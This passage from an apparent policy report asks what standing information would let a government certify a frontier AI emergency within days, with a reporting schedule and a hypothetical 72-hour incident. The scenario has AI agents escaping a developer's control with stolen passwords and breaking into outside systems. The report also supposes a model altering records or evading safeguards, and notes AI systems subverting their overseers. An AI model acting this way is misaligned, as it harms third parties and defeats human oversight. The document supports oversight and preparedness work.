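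Discretion makes an emergency order harder to justify. An official who orders a company to stop work will have to explain why to Congress, and probably to a court. Others can check whether a capital ratio was below the minimum, but they mostly have to take it on trust that examiners had good reason to be alarmed by what they read. Even with close access, the examiners may disagree among themselves. METR wrote that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain about how to put it together.

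## Which standing information would let a government certify an AI emergency within days?

A government could probably certify an AI emergency within three days if it already had four kinds of information about every frontier developer: a current list of its models (including unreleased ones), recent test results showing what each model can do, proof that the developer can shut them down, and the names of people who can answer questions at any hour. Officials could get most other facts within hours if they had arranged in advance how to request them. No government has tried this, so the case for it rests on the banking record, some published proposals, and calculations that use invented durations.

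### What officials would have to establish

In March 2023 the Treasury Secretary had to make two forecasts: that the ordinary rule would do serious harm, and that emergency action would help. Nobody had to ask which bank had failed. After an AI incident, officials may not know which model caused it, and stopping that model may do nothing about a similar one at another company. An AI certification would therefore need five elements:

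1. The event is real, and officials know its source.
2. The capability or failure is severe.
3. It could spread, or happen again at other developers.
4. Waiting would add to the harm.
5. The proposed measure would help.

American bills concentrate on severity and urgency. The AI Kill Switch Act's test is whether a system can cause catastrophic harm, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The same release says the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. The draft's threshold is 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks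 in if 50 deaths*. Severity and urgency can justify stopping one model, but officials also need to know whether to look at other developers and whether an order to stop the model would work.

Officials need the logs, the exact model version, and some evidence that the behaviour repeats. A blog post, *the first 72 hours after a frontier ai incident*, proposes that investigators secure these before anyone settles on an explanation. It warns that the developer has the fastest access to the evidence and the strongest reasons to reach a coherent story quickly. An apparent escape from monitoring might be a logging fault. Officials need to know enough about the source of the event to direct the order at the right company, but they don't need to know why the model acted as it did.

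**Severity.** If the test requires confirmed deaths, the finding will come too late. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes that three kinds of event should raise an alarm at once, whether or not anyone has been hurt: a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, someone steals its weights, or the developer loses control of it. The idea comes from the World Health Organization, whose members must report any case of smallpox.

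They tested all eight of their criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The criteria worked reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, and less well for harm that builds up slowly across many people. The criteria are meant for deciding when countries should coordinate, and an official who wants to shut down a company's research should need stronger evidence than they require.

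**Spread.** Copies of the same model may be running elsewhere, or another developer's model may be able to do the same thing. One company can't check the second possibility because it doesn't see its rivals' unreleased models. Small incidents at several companies can also add up to a large one. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU rules require financial firms to combine computer incidents that share a cause, while California's AI law refers to a "single incident" and has no such provision.

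**Delay.** If the number of affected systems doubles every *d* hours, a delay of *t* hours multiplies it by:

*growth* = 2^(*t* ÷ *d*)

A three-day delay multiplies the number of affected systems by 64 if that number doubles every 12 hours, but only by two if it doubles every three days. Officials can estimate the doubling time only during the crisis, from at least two counts of affected systems. They can find out in advance how much computing power the model could reach, which limits how far the number could grow.

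**Officials need to know whether an emergency measure would help.** *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control of an AI would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. An order meant to regain control is useful only in the costly cases. If thieves have already copied a model's weights, an order to switch off the developer's computers won't affect the copies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND, says containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Officials also need to know whom a shutdown would harm, such as a hospital that uses the model to schedule surgery.

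Requiring all five elements makes the finding harder than it looks. If officials are 90 percent sure of each one, and the elements are independent, the probability that all five hold is:

0.9^5 ≈ 0.59

The elements usually occur together, because a more severe failure is also more likely to spread, so the real probability should be higher than 59 percent. Even 59 percent would easily justify a short order that imposes little burden to guard against a possible catastrophe. But a law that required near-certainty on every element would hardly ever allow a finding within days.

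### What to hold and what to ask for

Officials should already have the facts that change slowly but take a long time to collect. For facts that change by the hour, they need a channel and a format for receiving reports. They can leave the causes of the emergency to a later investigation.

| Element | Held in advance | Obtainable within hours | Collectable only afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, with a known source | List of models and where they run | Logs, model version, whether the behaviour repeats | Why the model did it |
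| Severe | Test results for the model | Which systems it has reached | Total harm |
| Could spread or recur | Comparable tests at other developers | Other developers' searches of their own logs | Copies that nobody found in time |
| Delay adds harm | Computing power within the model's reach | Repeated counts of affected systems | How fast it was really spreading |
| Measure would help | Results of shutdown drills, list of dependent users | Effect of a partial shutdown | Whether the order was worth its cost |

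Even the last column has limits, because no investigation can establish what would have happened without the order. Nobody could establish this for the banks in 2023 either.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes using standing information to define an incident. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why the model is safe enough. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it within 24 hours. If the developer had claimed that its model couldn't leave a test environment, an escape would immediately count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. But the developer would write the case before public release, so a model that it uses only internally might never have one.

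### A schedule

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives a broad list of what developers could report, including training runs, computing power, uses, test results, incidents, near misses and security. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind and some co-authors were on its staff, so the list comes partly from people inside a developer. It leaves open when and how often developers should report.

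*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on how officials would notice a threat and respond to it. It proposes that the government regularly interview researchers at the top three to five developers, perhaps every month, and place auditors inside the companies. It also proposes written plans, regular drills and a hotline whose staff would recognise an AI emergency. RAND's report recommends tracking computing power and considering mandatory reports. It also finds no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and collecting more data won't by itself establish one.

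*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed list of information to disclose about models that developers use internally. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research.

The schedule below combines these proposals with lessons from banking. "Inferred" in the last column marks an item or detail drawn from the banking cases rather than from a published proposal. The frequencies are also inferred, except for the 90-day limit on tests. The "certifying office" is whichever federal office would prepare the finding.

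| Item | Contents | Frequency | Recipient | Check on accuracy | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and internal uses | Each model's origin, its users, how many agents it runs and what they can reach | Before first internal use, then monthly | Certifying office | Embedded evaluators compare it with access logs | Charnock and colleagues; advance notice inferred |
| Computing use | Chips at each site, and shares for training, internal use and customers | Monthly | Certifying office | Cloud companies' bills, electricity use | Kolt and colleagues, Somani and colleagues |
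| Test results | Hacking, weapons and evasion of control, with and without safeguards | Each major internal update, or every 90 days if sooner | Government testers and certifying office | Testers repeat a sample | Kolt and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues |
| Security status | Who can copy the weights, number of serious unfixed weaknesses, last outside test | Quarterly | Certifying office, summary only | Outside specialists try to break in | Kolt and colleagues; summary inferred |
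| Incidents and near misses | Counts by type, and the share of planted misbehaviour that monitoring catches | Monthly | Certifying office | Planted tests, reports from employees | Kolt and colleagues; planted tests inferred |
| AI's part in AI research | Researchers' time, human review of training code, speed of progress | Quarterly | Government testers | Embedded evaluators | Chan and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues |
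| Dependent users | Hospitals, utilities and agencies that a shutdown would hurt, and their fallback | Every 6 months | Certifying office | Calls to some of the users | Inferred |
| Contacts | Three people with authority to answer at any hour | On any change, with a test call each quarter | Certifying office | Unannounced calls | Wasil and colleagues; authority inferred |
| Shutdown | Time needed to stop each model, and who can order it | Twice a year | Certifying office | Timed drill | AI Kill Switch Act; drill inferred |

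This comes to at least 56 reports, calls and drills a year for each developer, or about one a week. The largest banks file a liquidity report every working day, so the number isn't extreme for companies of this size. The tests are the main expense. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the more complex ones need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably, but developers already run many of them before a release. The schedule might burden a small developer much more, which is a reason to apply it only to the few companies at the frontier.

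The list of models needs a careful definition, because a list of only unreleased models would leave out a public model that also runs half of the company's research. Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models by what they do, such as writing training code or testing other models, rather than by whether the public can use them. They also suggest reporting how long agents typically work without human steering, whether seconds, minutes, hours or days. An official could tell from this how much an agent might do before anyone noticed.

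The case for shutdown drills comes from Silicon Valley Bank, which had not tested its borrowing arrangements. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. If nobody has tested that ability, it may not work, or it may take six hours instead of the expected six minutes. Likewise, a contact is useless if the person who answers has to wait for the company's lawyers.

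Planted tests would let officials correct the incident log for what monitoring misses. Suppose that a company's security staff secretly plant 50 harmful actions in a month and monitoring catches 10 of them. If the log shows 30 real flags, the estimated number of real harmful actions is:

30 ÷ (10 ÷ 50) = 150

Real misbehaviour may be harder to catch than planted misbehaviour, so 150 could be too low.

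#### False alarms

Near misses belong in the log because they can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone, but they also make false alarms more common. Suppose that developers together log 1,000 events a month and one of them is the start of an emergency. If officials' screening catches a true emergency 95 percent of the time and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is:

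0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.02 × 999) ≈ 0.045

Only about one alarm in 22 would be real. That rate is tolerable if an alarm leads to a phone call, but not if it leads to a shutdown order.

An alarm triggered by the existence of a continuous harm would always be on, so it would not help officials identify an emergency. Gomez and colleagues argue that officials should instead react to an abnormal change in the harm's rate or severity. Banks already treat fraud losses this way. Routine logs would give officials the baseline they need to detect such a change.

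The same approach would help with AI's part in AI research. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring how researchers spend their time, how much of the research budget goes to computers and other capital, and how often AI systems subvert the people overseeing them. However, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that such measures lag behind events, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which the measures would trigger limits.

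Lawmakers may want these figures anyway. California's November 2026 recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input (Newsroom America, *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026). An official could therefore have the right figures but no agreed threshold for calling them an emergency.

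#### Secrecy and theft

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret. For example, a rival could infer what a company is building from how it divides its computing power. Kolt and colleagues would let only governments see details of how a company develops its models, and might restrict the most dangerous findings to certain agencies. They also warn that if companies must disclose the results of safety tests, some may avoid testing rigorously. The schedule would reduce that temptation by requiring the tests themselves, and the law could protect companies from being sued over what they report.

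To limit the damage from a theft, the company keeps the details of unfixed security weaknesses and, under the schedule, sends only a summary, such as "four serious weaknesses, the oldest 40 days old". The test results are harder to protect this way because government testers need enough detail to repeat the tests.

Leaving records with the company creates a problem that banks don't have. In a loss of control, the model might be able to alter the records that officials need, or use details of the safeguards to get around them. Someone outside the company should keep a dated copy of the basic list of models on an offline computer. This copy would also be a target, but it could contain too little to be of much use to a thief.

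### One incident over 72 hours

A hypothetical incident can show how much time the schedule might save. It resembles the real attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which lawmakers cited when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

At midnight on Thursday, a developer discovers that agents running on its unreleased model have used stolen passwords to work on rented computers outside the company, and are breaking into other organisations' systems from there. The company thinks it has cut them off but isn't sure. Officials consider ordering it to suspend the model, and ordering two other developers to disconnect similar agents from the internet. Both versions count time from the company's discovery of the problem.

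All the durations are illustrative, and only the four days for a new test are based on a real case, the AI Security Institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. The collecting tasks run at the same time, so that stage takes as long as its longest task.

| Stage and task | Hours with the schedule | Hours without it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing: the company tells a government office | 6 | 6 |
| Noticing: the report reaches the certifying office | 1 | 12 |
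| Collecting: usable logs | 8 | 24 |
| Collecting: answers from other developers | 6 | 36 |
| Collecting: who depends on the models | 4 | 30 |
| Collecting: what the model can do | 0, already tested | 96 |
| Interpreting | 8 | 24 |
| Deciding | 8 | 8 |
| **Total** | **31** | **146** |

#### With the schedule

At 6 a.m. on Friday, the company calls the number it tested last month. By 7 a.m. the certifying office has opened its file on the model. The file shows that the company has used the model internally for four weeks, mostly to write code, and that government testers have confirmed the model can take over a poorly guarded company network. It also lists two other developers whose models did about as well in the same test.

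Officials ask all three companies for logs in the agreed format. Of the other two companies, one finds the same pattern of stolen passwords and one finds nothing. By 3 p.m. officials know that suspending the unreleased model would hurt no outside users, but a hospital group relies on agents from one of the other two companies. The hospital group says it can manage without them for two days.

The first company reports that 300 agents got out. Its monitoring caught 60 percent of planted misbehaviour last month, so officials assume the true number is nearer 500. Embedded evaluators examine the company's systems and find agents it had missed. At 11 p.m. officials have a case on all five elements, and the finding is ready at 7 a.m. on Saturday, 31 hours after the discovery.

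#### Without the schedule

The company again makes its first call at 6 a.m. on Friday, but to a state emergency office. Wasil and colleagues describe a problem that could easily follow, in which a staff member receives a worrying report and doesn't know who to send it to. The report reaches the certifying office at 6 p.m.

Officials there have never heard of the model. They ask for logs, and the company's lawyers ask what will happen to the logs. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* mentions that organisations hit by cyberattacks may withhold information because they fear legal liability or damage to their reputation. The logs arrive on Saturday evening in the company's own format. It takes officials until Sunday morning to find out which other developers have similar models and get answers from them.

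The test of the model starts on Friday evening and ends on Tuesday evening. With a day to interpret everything and eight hours to decide, the finding is ready at 2 a.m. on Thursday, 146 hours after the discovery. If the number of affected systems doubled every day until the order, the 115 hours between the two findings would multiply it by about 28:

2^(115 ÷ 24) ≈ 28

#### What drives the difference

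Of the 115 hours, 88 come from collecting, 16 from interpreting and 11 from noticing. The total therefore depends mostly on the four-day test. If officials accepted the company's own results, or finished a rough test in one day, the longest wait would be for answers from the other developers, and the total would fall from 146 hours to 86, only 14 hours over the three-day target.

Officials probably wouldn't wait for the test. In 1998 and 2008 they acted within days on what firms told them. In this incident, if the law allowed it, they could issue a provisional order on Saturday based on the company's word that only its own model was involved, which would leave the second developer's agents online. Or they could distrust the company and disconnect every developer's agents, including those the hospitals use. The schedule may therefore affect whether officials have stopped the right agents by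 hour 72 more than whether they have acted at all.

In a scenario of runaway AI research, Wasil and colleagues would also have the government act early, halting development of the dangerous system, securing its weights and gathering experts, all within the first 48 hours. Officials would need some of the same facts to do this, such as where the weights are stored.

Both versions allow only eight hours for the decision, which may be optimistic. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, points out that reporting an incident is not the same as responding to it, and says it knows of no federal plan for what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Plans and practice could help. RAND's *Planning for Significant Cyber Incidents* recommends contingency plans that settle everyone's role and what information they must share, and RAND is running exercises that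 simulate a meeting of the president's top security advisers in an AI crisis. Both versions would still miss the target if those advisers disagreed for four days.

The schedule would save much less time if the attacker were a stranger using an open-weight model, though officials could still use their list to rule out the supervised companies fairly quickly.

### The smallest useful set

The example can also show which kinds of preparation matter most. Each row starts from the 31-hour version, removes one kind of preparation, and substitutes the corresponding duration from the unprepared version.

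| What is missing | Total hours |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 |
| Direct contact with the certifying office | 42 |
| Agreed log format and channel | 47 |
| List of dependent users | 53 |
| Knowledge of similar models elsewhere | 59 |
| Current test results | 119 |

On these invented figures, only missing test results delay the finding beyond 72 hours. Removing several of the other items at once would matter less than it seems, because the work of collecting them overlaps.

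Test results depend on the list of models, since nobody can test a model they don't know exists. They also go out of date as soon as the company starts using a better model, so the schedule asks for notice before first internal use. A House bill from June 2026 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

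The contacts save fewer hours in the example, but they cost almost nothing, and every request for fresh information goes through them. The shutdown drill doesn't appear in the table because it affects the fifth element more than the timing. Without the drill, officials might certify an emergency in 31 hours and then issue an order that the company can't carry out.

The smallest useful set is therefore the list of models, the test results, the contacts and the shutdown drill. At the frequencies in the schedule, this set requires at least 22 reports, calls and drills a year from each developer instead of 56. It also leaves out the most dangerous secrets, such as unfixed security weaknesses. Some governments would need new powers even for this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists among the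 gaps in Britain's rules legal powers to get access to models, controls on internal deployment and a power to stop.

The next addition should be the incident log with its catch rate, because it gives officials a reason to doubt a company's claim that everything is under control, as examiners' earlier findings did at Signature Bank.

The small set is designed for a sudden incident and would be inadequate for a gradual emergency, such as AI speeding up AI research so much that nobody could oversee it. There might be no escape and no victim, and the evidence would be measurements taken over many months. METR needed 78 days to study this at a single company. To certify such an emergency within days, a government would need to be collecting the quarterly research figures already and to have decided beforehand what change in them should cause concern.
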